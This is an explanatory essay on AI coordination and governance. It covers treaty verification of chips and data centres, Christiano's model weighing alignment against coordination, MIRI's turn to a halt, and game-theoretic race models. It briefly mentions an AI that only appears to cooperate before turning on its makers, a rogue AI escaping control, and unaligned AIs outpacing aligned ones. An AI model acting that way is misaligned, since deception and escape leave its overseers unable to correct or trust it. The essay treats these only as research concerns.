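Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find, yet their proposed treaty sets the limit at 16. They concede that a few researchers exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary computers might escape notice altogether. They also concede that the treaty would end the United States' lead, deprive people of useful AI, and give governments powers that they could abuse, though Scher and colleagues consider the present course more dangerous in that respect.

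The draft lets countries keep their chips, so they could break out of the treaty quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI in the meantime. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because they expect inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough.

They believe their plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but they say the political will does not exist. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of a book that argues for such a ban, acknowledges that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

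### How much could inspectors verify now?

Baker and colleagues, who include nobody from MIRI, are more cautious about the technology. They describe six largely separate ways to verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months:

| Method | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Record what the chip has done | Needs secure chips and trustworthy suppliers |
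| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the activity | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Reveal inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
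| National intelligence | Look for all kinds of violation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people are available almost immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until engineers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but those answers would still have to be built into devices and survive a hostile intelligence service's attempts to defeat them.

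Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They judge that countries cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The estimate is fairly robust, since they assume that distributed training works well, algorithms improve quickly and armies use AI for secret work. Their report is not wholly independent of the treaty proposal, because Scher is one of its many co-authors.

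One of the report's schemes would also reduce the conflict with secrecy. Countries would install simple monitoring devices in their data centres and jointly build a separate one that they had all inspected. Computers there would check the monitored work and report whether it followed the rules, without revealing the models or data. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that such tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

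Researchers from the US and China are now working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) compared approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It found that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that any practical arrangement would need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. So engineers might remove the technical obstacle within several years, but they had not done so by the end of 2026, and hardly anybody had started working on it in 2016.

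### What was binding at the end of 2026?

No treaty limited how powerful an AI anyone could build. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel could help the two governments manage an accident, but it doesn't restrict what either may develop.

Two months later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work in practice. Military AI is also an awkward place to begin. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years' work, because armies won't show rivals how their weapons operate.

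Some national laws did bind AI developers and their suppliers. American export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to many countries, but such controls slow a country's rivals rather than the country itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that better verification could replace some of these blanket bans by letting American companies sell chips abroad if they could show that buyers weren't using them for forbidden purposes. The chip industry would then have a commercial reason to support verification. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers and protects people who report violations, but it doesn't limit how capable a model may become.

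The United States, where most of the leading companies were based, had no comparable federal law. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that technology lobbyists appeared to have reversed a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would let China overtake the United States. Senior legislators from both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals. Reliable verification would weaken that argument, because Congress could regulate American developers with more confidence that China was restraining its own.

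## If agreement is needed in the end, why work on alignment first?

Even if researchers solve alignment, someone may later invent another technology that is safe only if nobody misuses it. In "Handling destructive technology", Christiano raised this as an objection to his own work, since solving alignment might then just be "delaying the inevitable".

He put the objection as a dilemma about whether humanity gets its "house in order", by which he meant coordinating well enough to cope with any destructive technology. If people manage this before powerful AI arrives, nobody will build unsafe AI. If they never manage it, some later technology will ruin them even if AI doesn't. In either case, solving alignment in advance seems to make no difference.

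One reader objected that institutions that can restrain people might fail against something superhuman, just as a well-run household would not stay that way if a comic-book villain moved in. Christiano replied that nobody in a world with its house fully in order would get as far as building a powerful unsafe AI, so that world would be safe even if building one would destroy everything at once.

Christiano's answer depends on a possibility the dilemma leaves out, which is that people fail to coordinate before AI arrives but succeed before the next destructive technology does. In that case they need alignment to survive the period in between. He also argued that powerful AI would make the later coordination easier, for instance by doing most of the monitoring.

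In *Surveil things, not people*, Christiano (2018) worried that the later technologies might let one person easily destroy the world by freely using their share of humanity's resources. World output in 2018 was roughly $11,000 per person, so he was worried about something an ordinary person could afford. He thought society would have to change significantly to cope. The title suggests that he preferred monitoring things to monitoring people, as does his imagined agency, which guards chip factories and leaves individuals mostly alone.

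### How much of alignment's value survives?

Christiano tried to quantify his answer in early 2017, in an online discussion with Wei Dai. Dai expected AIs acting for people to run into unsettled philosophical questions, such as how to merge with other AIs on fair terms or how to improve themselves safely. He thought some of these would need answers quickly, and that a wrong answer could do great harm. Christiano thought these problems resembled destructive technologies, in that good coordination could deal with both and neither made alignment much less valuable.

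He supported this with what he called a very crude model. Let P1 be the chance that people coordinate before anyone builds AI that would be catastrophic without alignment. Let P2 be the chance that they do so before the next hurdle after that. If there were no later hurdle, solving alignment would rescue every world that had failed to coordinate before AI, so it would be worth 1 − P1. With a later hurdle, it rescues only the worlds that coordinate between the two, so it is worth P2 − P1. Christiano claimed that at least half the value survives:

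$$\frac{P_2-P_1}{1-P_1}\ge\frac{1}{2}$$

The left-hand side, *q*, is the chance that people coordinate in time for the next hurdle, given that they didn't before AI. The table uses an invented figure of 0.2 for P1. With that figure, solving alignment would be worth 0.8 if there were no later hurdle.

| *q* | P2 | Value of solving alignment | Share of the value that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | one half |
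| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | one quarter |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | one tenth |

The surviving share is *q*, whatever P1 is. Someone who doubts that people will coordinate before AI has a low P1, which makes alignment more valuable, but someone who doubts that they will ever coordinate also has a low *q*, which makes it less valuable. To put alignment first, Christiano had to be fairly pessimistic about coordination before AI and fairly optimistic about coordination after it.

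Dai thought one half was far too high. Dai read Christiano's post as arguing only that AI could help people coordinate as much as it helped them create destructive technology, and did not see how that justified the figure.

A simple calculation, which is not in the exchange, supports Dai. Suppose that each year people have a 1% chance of coordinating and a 4% chance of building dangerous AI. They coordinate first about one time in five, which gives the P1 of 0.2. If the next hurdle also has a 4% chance of arriving each year, *q* is 0.2 too. If AI speeds up coordination and destruction equally, one of them will happen sooner, but the odds of which comes first stay the same. For *q* to reach one half, the next hurdle must be only a quarter as likely as dangerous AI to arrive in a given year, or AI must speed up coordination four times as much as it speeds up destruction.

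Christiano had some reasons to expect AI to make coordination easier. Besides helping with monitoring, he guessed in the 2018 interview, AI systems would be better than people at finding compromises that avoid war. He was fairly sure of this only in the long run, and he acknowledged that early systems might be very good at fighting and poor at diplomacy. The early systems matter most here because they would exist while people tried to coordinate before the next hurdle.

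The model is also too pessimistic because it counts every world that reaches the next hurdle uncoordinated as lost. Suppose *q* is only 0.25, but half of the uncoordinated worlds survive by luck and get another try at the same odds. The chance of coordinating eventually rises to 0.4. Dai's figure may therefore have been right without seriously weakening the case for alignment. Losing three-fifths of the value matters if some other project is nearly as good, but not if alignment is ten times better than anything else. Christiano admitted that the loss could look larger when measured in money, because later hurdles might make other projects a better use of it.

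### Would unaligned AIs wait?

Dai also objected to the comparison between philosophical problems and destructive technologies. Nearly everyone wants to avoid destruction, including an AI with the wrong goals, so aligned and unaligned AIs would both have a reason to help prevent it. Unaligned AIs have no such reason to help with a philosophical problem. If aligned AIs have to consult slow humans before they merge or improve themselves, unaligned ones won't agree to wait for the answer. They will go ahead together and gain an advantage.

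Another participant replied that unaligned AIs might also have complicated goals and need just as long to work out what they wanted. That could happen, but aligned AIs could hardly count on it. Dai's objection is convincing if unaligned AIs already have a lot of power, in which case the time spent consulting people is part of the efficiency gap. It is much weaker if alignment reduces efficiency so little that few developers do without it.

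In a more recent talk, Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science, extended the original objection. He argued that, whether or not a rogue AI ever escapes control, the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. He also argued that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them.

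Christiano's model can accommodate this. If alignment work makes AI arrive sooner, people have less time to coordinate beforehand, so P1 falls. If it also brings forward the next destructive technology, *q* falls as well. Suppose the work lowers P1 from 0.2 to 0.15 and *q* from 0.5 to 0.25. Humanity's chance is then about 0.36 if the work succeeds, compared with 0.2 if nobody had tried. Alignment is still worth having, but the gain is 16 percentage points instead of 40. If the work fails, it reduces the chance from 0.2 to 0.15. Nielsen's argument is therefore most worrying for research that makes AI more useful today and has only a small chance of solving the long-term problem.

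### Why was technical research a better buy?

In the 2018 interview, Wiblin asked Christiano how much of the uncertainty about the outcome came from technical research and how much from the behaviour of companies and governments. Christiano thought the largest source was how hard the alignment problem would turn out to be. He put people's behaviour second, including how much they invested in safety and how well they could reach agreements. He thought the amount of technical research done in advance mattered less than either.

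He still favoured technical research because it was so easy to increase. He said that increasing it by 10% would be "incredibly cheap", whereas a similarly big change in how people behave would be "a kind of epic project".

Suppose that $10 million of extra research adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a good outcome, and that a $1 billion campaign to change governments' behaviour adds 3 points. These figures are invented. The campaign achieves more in total, but the research achieves about 33 times as much per dollar. Somebody with $10 million should therefore pay for research, even if they believe that behaviour matters more.

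However, Christiano's comparison is not quite fair, because more research is an input, while a change in how people behave is a result. The corresponding input would be 10% more people working on coordination, which would also have been cheap in 2018. Nobody knew how much either group would achieve. He could reply that extra alignment researchers at least had well-defined problems to work on, but he would then be arguing that alignment is more tractable, and the low cost of extra research doesn't show that.

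He did not apply the argument to everyone. He told Dai that other work on getting humanity's house in order might be more promising than alignment. He suspected it wasn't, but said the answer made little practical difference to him because of his comparative advantage. That is a good reason for a theoretical computer scientist to do technical work, but a diplomat could use the same reasoning to work on coordination instead.

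Dai recommended something similar. He thought Christiano and MIRI were both relying on conditions that probably wouldn't hold, and that betting on one or two approaches would waste a great deal of expected value. He did not want Christiano to stop, but he wanted people to pursue other approaches at the same time.

### The challenge to tackle coordination head-on

Another critic in the discussion with Dai, almost certainly the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, had been trying to persuade people that safety and performance would conflict sharply. He was surprised that most didn't find this obvious. He wanted researchers to address the coordination problem "head-on" and try to solve it before AGI took off.

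Christiano accepted that aligned systems would cost more to build and run, but asked why the extra cost should be 1000% rather than 10% or 0.1%, all of which seemed plausible to him. He guessed that this overhead would grow more slowly than the systems themselves, and had seen no strong argument that it must grow as fast.

In this exchange he apologised for perhaps having seemed dismissive of coordination, and said he had recently spent a little time on the problem and found a lot of promising work to do. He then gave two reasons for continuing to work on alignment. It had a reasonable chance of succeeding even if nobody could solve the coordination problem, and convincing evidence that alignment was hard would help get AI researchers to coordinate.

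He also explained what would change his mind. If Krueger persuaded researchers to agree in advance to restrict access to AI if it proved dangerous, the second reason would become much weaker. Proof that alignment was impossible would remove the first reason, but it would also be the best possible evidence for the second.

Krueger did not change his mind. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, Krueger (2023) argued that AI safety is not purely a technical problem. Safety is expensive and a common good, so a developer who reduces the risk of human extinction receives only a small part of the benefit. In an interview, he said he did not expect alignment ever to become reliable enough to remove the existential risk. People would therefore need to be able to agree not to pursue some kinds of AI, which would take support from far more people than those already convinced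 of the danger.

The disagreement depends largely on the size of the overhead, which neither Krueger nor Christiano could establish in 2017. If it is 0.1%, Krueger's common-good problem almost disappears, because hardly anyone will refuse to accept so small an overhead. If it is 1000%, Christiano's technical programme has failed by his own standard, and the world needs the agreement that Krueger wanted people to start on.

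### Would proof of difficulty help people agree?

For each way of building powerful AI, Christiano expected to find either a general recipe for a competitive aligned version or a clear reason why none existed. If he could show that a line of AI research was dangerous because it had no such recipe, he expected he could convince people to treat it with care.

Christiano already had a possible example. A translation program might build a model of how people judge translations, then search for the translation that the model rates highest. He saw no way to get the benefit of this search safely, and admitted that this might be an insurmountable obstacle to his most ambitious goal. Earlier obstacles had eventually seemed surmountable, but he thought one might well turn out not to be.

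In 2018 Christiano said that machine-learning researchers were not very good at coping with a 30% chance of a huge problem, but would be far more motivated if it became clear that alignment was a serious one. He thought that if the world needed a drastic policy response, people should want to find out as soon as possible, and that the way to find out was to work on alignment and discover that it was hard. He therefore saw the possibility that alignment was extremely hard as a reason to do technical work, while some people argued that it made such work pointless because only a drastic policy response could help.

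Dai doubted that anyone would ever produce such proof. Efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible minds, so a general proof that nobody can build one is unlikely. Dai expected messy practical obstacles that made aligned AI slower and more expensive. A negative result would cover only a few designs, and the people who needed convincing would assume that some other design could work.

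Christiano accepted that a result might cover only one research programme, but thought this would be enough. The programme's developers might switch to a safer approach. If they carried on, they might at least agree that the world needed other measures.

Jessica Taylor's post about the differences between Christiano and MIRI had started the discussion. She expected that if Christiano's approach failed, researchers would within ten years have tried to make aligned versions of many algorithms. Each version would have turned out weaker than the original because it left out some source of the original's power. Though less tidy than a proof, a long record of such failures could be almost as persuasive.

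Krueger objected that nobody knew precisely what an "aligned version" of an algorithm was, so researchers might be unable to tell success from failure until an AI that had only appeared to cooperate turned on them. Taylor answered that if researchers never made the idea precise, everyone could see that they had failed. Taylor was right, but a failure this vague is a weak basis for a treaty, because a government that wants to keep building AI can always say that the researchers need more time.

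Christiano later became less hopeful that evidence would arrive in time. In 2022 he published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. He wrote that there would probably be no strong consensus about catastrophic AI until it already posed a meaningful yearly risk of ending humanity. Companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they would not have to solve it until it was too late. Even a consensus might produce a totally unproductive response. On this view, proof that alignment is difficult would still have some value, but it would do less to bring about an agreement than he had hoped in 2017.

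### Why did MIRI end up calling for a halt?

In 2017 MIRI doubted coordination at least as much as Christiano did, and had far less hope for prosaic methods. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thought that aligning the kind of AI people were building was most likely very difficult or impossible, that somebody would need to find new techniques first, and that trying to align the existing ones was particularly futile. MIRI therefore worked on the theory of idealised intelligent agents. Its researchers hoped that understanding reasoning itself would let them design a system whose behaviour they had good grounds to trust.

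The two camps also had different targets. Christiano wanted aligned AI to match its unaligned rivals, while MIRI wanted it to beat them so that its makers could prevent an unaligned AI from rapidly improving itself beyond anyone's control. Dai noted that some people at MIRI, such as Nate Soares, may have aimed higher because they thought matching the rivals would end badly, rather than because they were optimistic.

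MIRI had its own answer to the objection that agreement is needed in the end. Its plan was for a leading project to build the least powerful aligned AI that could stabilise the world situation. The project would use this AI to stop everybody else from building dangerous AI, without needing a worldwide agreement first, and then use the extra time to decide what to do next.

An online argument from about 2018 shows how little MIRI's sympathisers expected from governments. One participant claimed that strong global coordination was both necessary and sufficient, while technical safety might be neither. This participant argued that existing institutions were not designed for superintelligent actors, even aligned ones, and that a world that could agree never to build AGI could work on safety for as long as it liked. Another participant replied that a leading company might plausibly build an aligned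 AGI and save the world, but that expecting Trump, Putin and Xi to create a utopian world government without AGI was much crazier. The second participant also quoted Yudkowsky's view that discussing an arms race was pointless when nobody knew how to build a friendly AI.

Yudkowsky still held this view in late 2021. When somebody suggested that humanity's real difficulty was its inability to coordinate, he answered that he had written fiction about a world that shut down its computer industry, but that Earth would never do so. He thought the problem was still technical given any remotely plausible amount of coordination.

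Less than two years later, in March 2023, he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which would require the coordination he had dismissed. MIRI later took a similar position. *The Problem*, its statement of the case, calls on governments to halt development.

*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's account, describes MIRI's leaders as thinking catastrophe is about 99% likely and choosing to campaign for a stop to AGI research because everything else looks even worse, though they know the campaign will probably fail. MIRI had not become more optimistic about governments' ability to coordinate. The account also notes that other researchers who have studied the problem for years, including Christiano, consider catastrophe much less likely.

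Christiano's model helps explain the change. It gives the value of solving alignment, but the value of working on alignment also depends on how much the work raises the chance of a solution. Suppose a solution is worth 0.4. If a research programme raises the chance of finding one by 10 percentage points, it adds 4 points to humanity's prospects. If it raises the chance by only a tenth of a point, it adds 0.04 points. Someone who expects the second result should prefer a political campaign with even a 1% chance of achieving a halt.

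MIRI's *Summary* (2026) considers four courses governments could take. The United States could race to build superintelligence and control AI development everywhere. Governments could leave companies mostly alone. Countries could sabotage one another's projects, or threaten to. Under the fourth course, "Off Switch and Halt", countries would develop the means to monitor and restrict AI together, which could eventually lead to a moratorium. The draft treaty that MIRI's researchers published in 2025 shows what such a halt might involve.

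Building the means to halt AI development before deciding whether to halt it has a political advantage. A government that does not yet believe in the danger might help build a monitoring system as insurance and decide later whether to use it. In Christiano's terms, this would raise P1, because people would have less left to do once they were convinced.

Estimates of P1 may be too low. Grace observes that four of the people who seem to be giving in to arms race pressures also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity, and she asks what exactly prevents them from coordinating. If P1 is 0.6 instead of 0.2, solving alignment is worth half as much at any given *q*, and work on an early agreement looks better by comparison.

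### What did Christiano think later?

By December 2021, when he appeared on AXRP, Christiano had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team and left for the Alignment Research Center. His fullest statement on coordination from the next few years is in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, which begins with a long list of points they agreed on. One is that it would be hard to get the world not to build powerful AI. States would have to cooperate in ways they have often failed to manage before, even when the danger was plain to everyone and they had much less to gain by defecting.

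In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the world's handling of COVID lowered his confidence further. He is therefore more pessimistic than in 2016, when he thought the world could probably cope if prosaic AGI arrived before alignment. But this pessimism affects both probabilities in his model. If it reduced P1 from 0.2 to 0.1 and *q* from 0.5 to 0.3, the value of solving alignment would fall from 0.4 to 0.27, even though people would need it more often.

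Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky on what to do about it. Yudkowsky had written about "pivotal acts", in which a laboratory uses a very powerful AI to end the danger with a single action, for example by gaining overwhelming force and then restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano pointed out that the same force would let the laboratory dictate a new world order. States would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and he thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond.

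Christiano preferred ordinary political influence. He agreed that persuading governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gave human survival. MIRI's later campaign relies on this kind of influence, though MIRI is less hopeful about it than Christiano was.

He also explained more fully how aligned AI could help people through the period between AI and whatever comes next, without any single act having to settle everything. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and take the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. The demonstrations could make a later agreement easier, which gives some support for a higher *q*, although he gave no figure.

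In October 2023 he came closer to endorsing a slowdown than he had in 2016. In a post on regulation and companies' safety policies, he wrote that a world united in wanting to minimise catastrophic risk could reduce it significantly with a long, global and well-enforced pause on frontier AI and some kinds of computing hardware. He thought governments were unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause in Western countries alone while chip production continued. Development might move to places with laxer rules, and when the pause ended, developers could use the larger stock of chips to catch up quickly.

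In April 2024 the US government appointed him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. Such tests are one way to produce the clearer evidence he thought governments would need.

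## How did early AI governance researchers approach coordination?

A small group of researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, studied what would make agreement possible, while Christiano looked for ways to make it less necessary. Their field, AI governance, concerns the institutions and incentives of the people who build and use AI, whereas AI safety concerns how engineers build it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, led the institute's governance team. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said the team had almost a dozen people.

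Like Christiano, the governance researchers expected developers to race. They wanted to know what makes a race more or less dangerous, and how much people could change those factors.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced the race to build the first powerful AI to a simple game. It came out as an Oxford technical report, and a journal published it in 2016. The game has these ingredients:

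- There are *n* teams.
- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- All the teams feel the same enmity *e* towards each other, also from 0 to 1.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example of two countries, a world led by the rival was worth 40 points out of 100, which is an enmity of 0.6.

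The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, that seldom changes who wins, but if *μ* is 0.1, it nearly always does.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

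All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

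$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

The reasoning changes when every team knows the others' capabilities. Let *Δ* be the gap between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to drop its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, so its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI is 30% safe if enmity is 1, and 60% safe if enmity is 0.5. This is a more exact version of Christiano's remark that the world might survive a shortfall in competitiveness in line with the leaders' lead.

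In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the results of the formulas for all three cases in a race where *μ* is 2, so capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
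| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. A team with four rivals probably won't win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

More surprisingly, two hostile teams with no information are perfectly safe in this example, but the chance of disaster is 42% once they know each other's capabilities. Teams that know the race is close know that cutting precautions could decide it, while teams without that information have to choose one level of safety for both close and lopsided races.

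In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Knowing only their own can be riskier than knowing everyone's. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, the risk is 72% if teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if they know everyone's. Adding teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With a *μ* of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

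### What do the results depend on?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do. Teams therefore can't promise to be careful for as long as everyone else is, which is how rivals sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model shows what happens without coordination, so it isn't evidence that coordination would fail. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that friendlier teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium when it was especially dangerous.

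They also gave every team a payoff of zero in a disaster, which, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, means that a disaster affects all firms equally. A company that expected to survive an accident, or to leave most of the damage to others, would take more risk than the formulas predict. The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their AI is, which real developers don't. A developer that learned it was close to finishing might become more frightened and more careful, which would weaken the result about information. In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made their practical conclusions conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

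Some of the results do not hold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can develop AI at full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

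The firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.

The trade-off is clearest when the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that their profits would grow by 8% a year if both raced and by 4% if both kept pace with safety. Racing adds 4 percentage points of growth, so both do better by keeping pace with safety if racing carries the equivalent of more than a 4% yearly chance of disaster. The firms in this model care only about profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at lower levels of risk.

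Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. If a firm can hide its latest AI for a while before deploying it, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. The two findings are compatible because knowing a rival's position makes a single gamble more tempting, while watching its conduct lets a firm respond to a breach. Transparency is therefore likely to help developers who have some understanding with each other to protect, and it may do harm where they have none.

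*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, considered how a leader might persuade a laggard to give up the race. Paying the laggard doesn't work well. It can take a lump sum and keep racing, and it can foresee that a leader paying in instalments will stop once the laggard is too far behind to catch up. Sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

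In their model, such bargains can work even if the leader and the laggard can't monitor each other perfectly. But when being first is very valuable, they work only if the gap between the two is moderate. A laggard that is close behind may prefer to race, and a leader that is far ahead has no reason to bargain.

More recent opponents of racing use only parts of the 2016 model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites it to support the assumption that racing means sacrificing some safety, but denies that states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

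### Bostrom on openness

If a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, then publishing research could be dangerous because it helps everyone else catch up. Bostrom examined this problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2016 technical report that appeared in a journal the following year. The question was topical because OpenAI had just launched with openness as part of its public identity, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, had argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible.

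Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in their computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. In a January 2017 talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, he tentatively suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and not ahead at all if they shared everything.

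A smaller lead would deprive the front-runner of the chance to pause for safety work. Some of this work may be possible only when the rest of the AI is finished, and Bostrom imagined that it might take six months. A developer with a two-year lead could do it and still be first, but a developer with a three-month lead would have to let somebody less careful go ahead to do it. If there were many competitors close behind, at least one of them would probably be willing to proceed without safeguards.

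If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead could use it without being overtaken. Bostrom thought this handicap might be temporary. The leading developer could use the slower AI until somebody found a better method, or until it had achieved enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching the faster, more dangerous kind.

Bostrom's pause is a much more modest slowdown than the ban Christiano had in mind in 2016. One developer holds back for some months near the end of development, which it can do without a treaty if it has a lead. In the race model, this corresponds to the leader using its lead, *Δ*, for safety. The approach is weak because it depends on the leader being both careful and well ahead, and an outsider can do little to make either happen.

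Bostrom briefly considered slower progress across the whole field. He noted that AI safety research was probably growing faster than capabilities research. If that growth would continue even if AI advanced more slowly, slower progress might be desirable, because safety would make up a larger share of the field by the time it mattered. Such direct arguments for delay are rare in the literature of the period, and he confined this one to a footnote.

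He didn't conclude that developers should keep everything secret. Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. It also lets outsiders examine an AI's safety, which he thought people inside a project could more easily deceive themselves about than its abilities, since they get more objective feedback on what an AI can do. His verdict depended on what developers shared:

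- **Safety techniques.** Sharing them seemed "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't give away too much else.
- **Goals, values and governance.** Openness about these was generally welcome too, because rivals who expect to benefit from a competitor's success have less reason to rush.
- **Capabilities.** Publishing what AI can do and how fast it is improving helps society prepare, but it may also intensify the race, as Armstrong and colleagues had found.
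- **Algorithms and source code.** Publishing these was useful in the near term and potentially dangerous close to the end.

In his talk he recommended "openness for now". Later, the leading groups that trusted one another would coordinate or pool their research, withhold science and algorithms until it was safe to release them, and make credible commitments to share the benefits. But he had already pointed out in his paper that if developers can stop being open when it suits them, their openness today doesn't commit them to sharing anything tomorrow, so it gives the public little protection against a monopoly.

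Bostrom called his conclusions tentative and preliminary. He was fairly pessimistic about coordination because he thought a larger pool of competitors would find it harder to avoid a race to the bottom. He wrote that in a tight race, a leader might be unable to slow down without giving up its lead.

### Dafoe's research agenda

Armstrong and colleagues left open how rivals might trust each other or agree on anything. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, turned that question into a research programme. He finished a first draft in July 2017 and published the full agenda in August 2018. It consists mostly of questions, and he warned readers not to expect strong advice about which to work on.

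He defined a technology race as a competition in which being ahead of others brings large gains. Competitors in such a race have strong incentives to give up safety, openness and democratic control for a better chance of winning. He asked whether races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. He found this plausible, but also cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. He also asked how sure a leader could be of its rivals' progress, whether it could keep its lead by closing its research, and what kind of event might start a race, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik had done in 1957.

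#### How much would safety cost?

Dafoe thought the difficulty of governing AI depended on how much performance developers had to give up for safety. He set out a range of views:

| Difficulty | Cost of making an AI safe, relative to the cost of developing it |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% |
| Medium | 10–100% |
| Hard or nearly impossible | Over 100%, perhaps far over |

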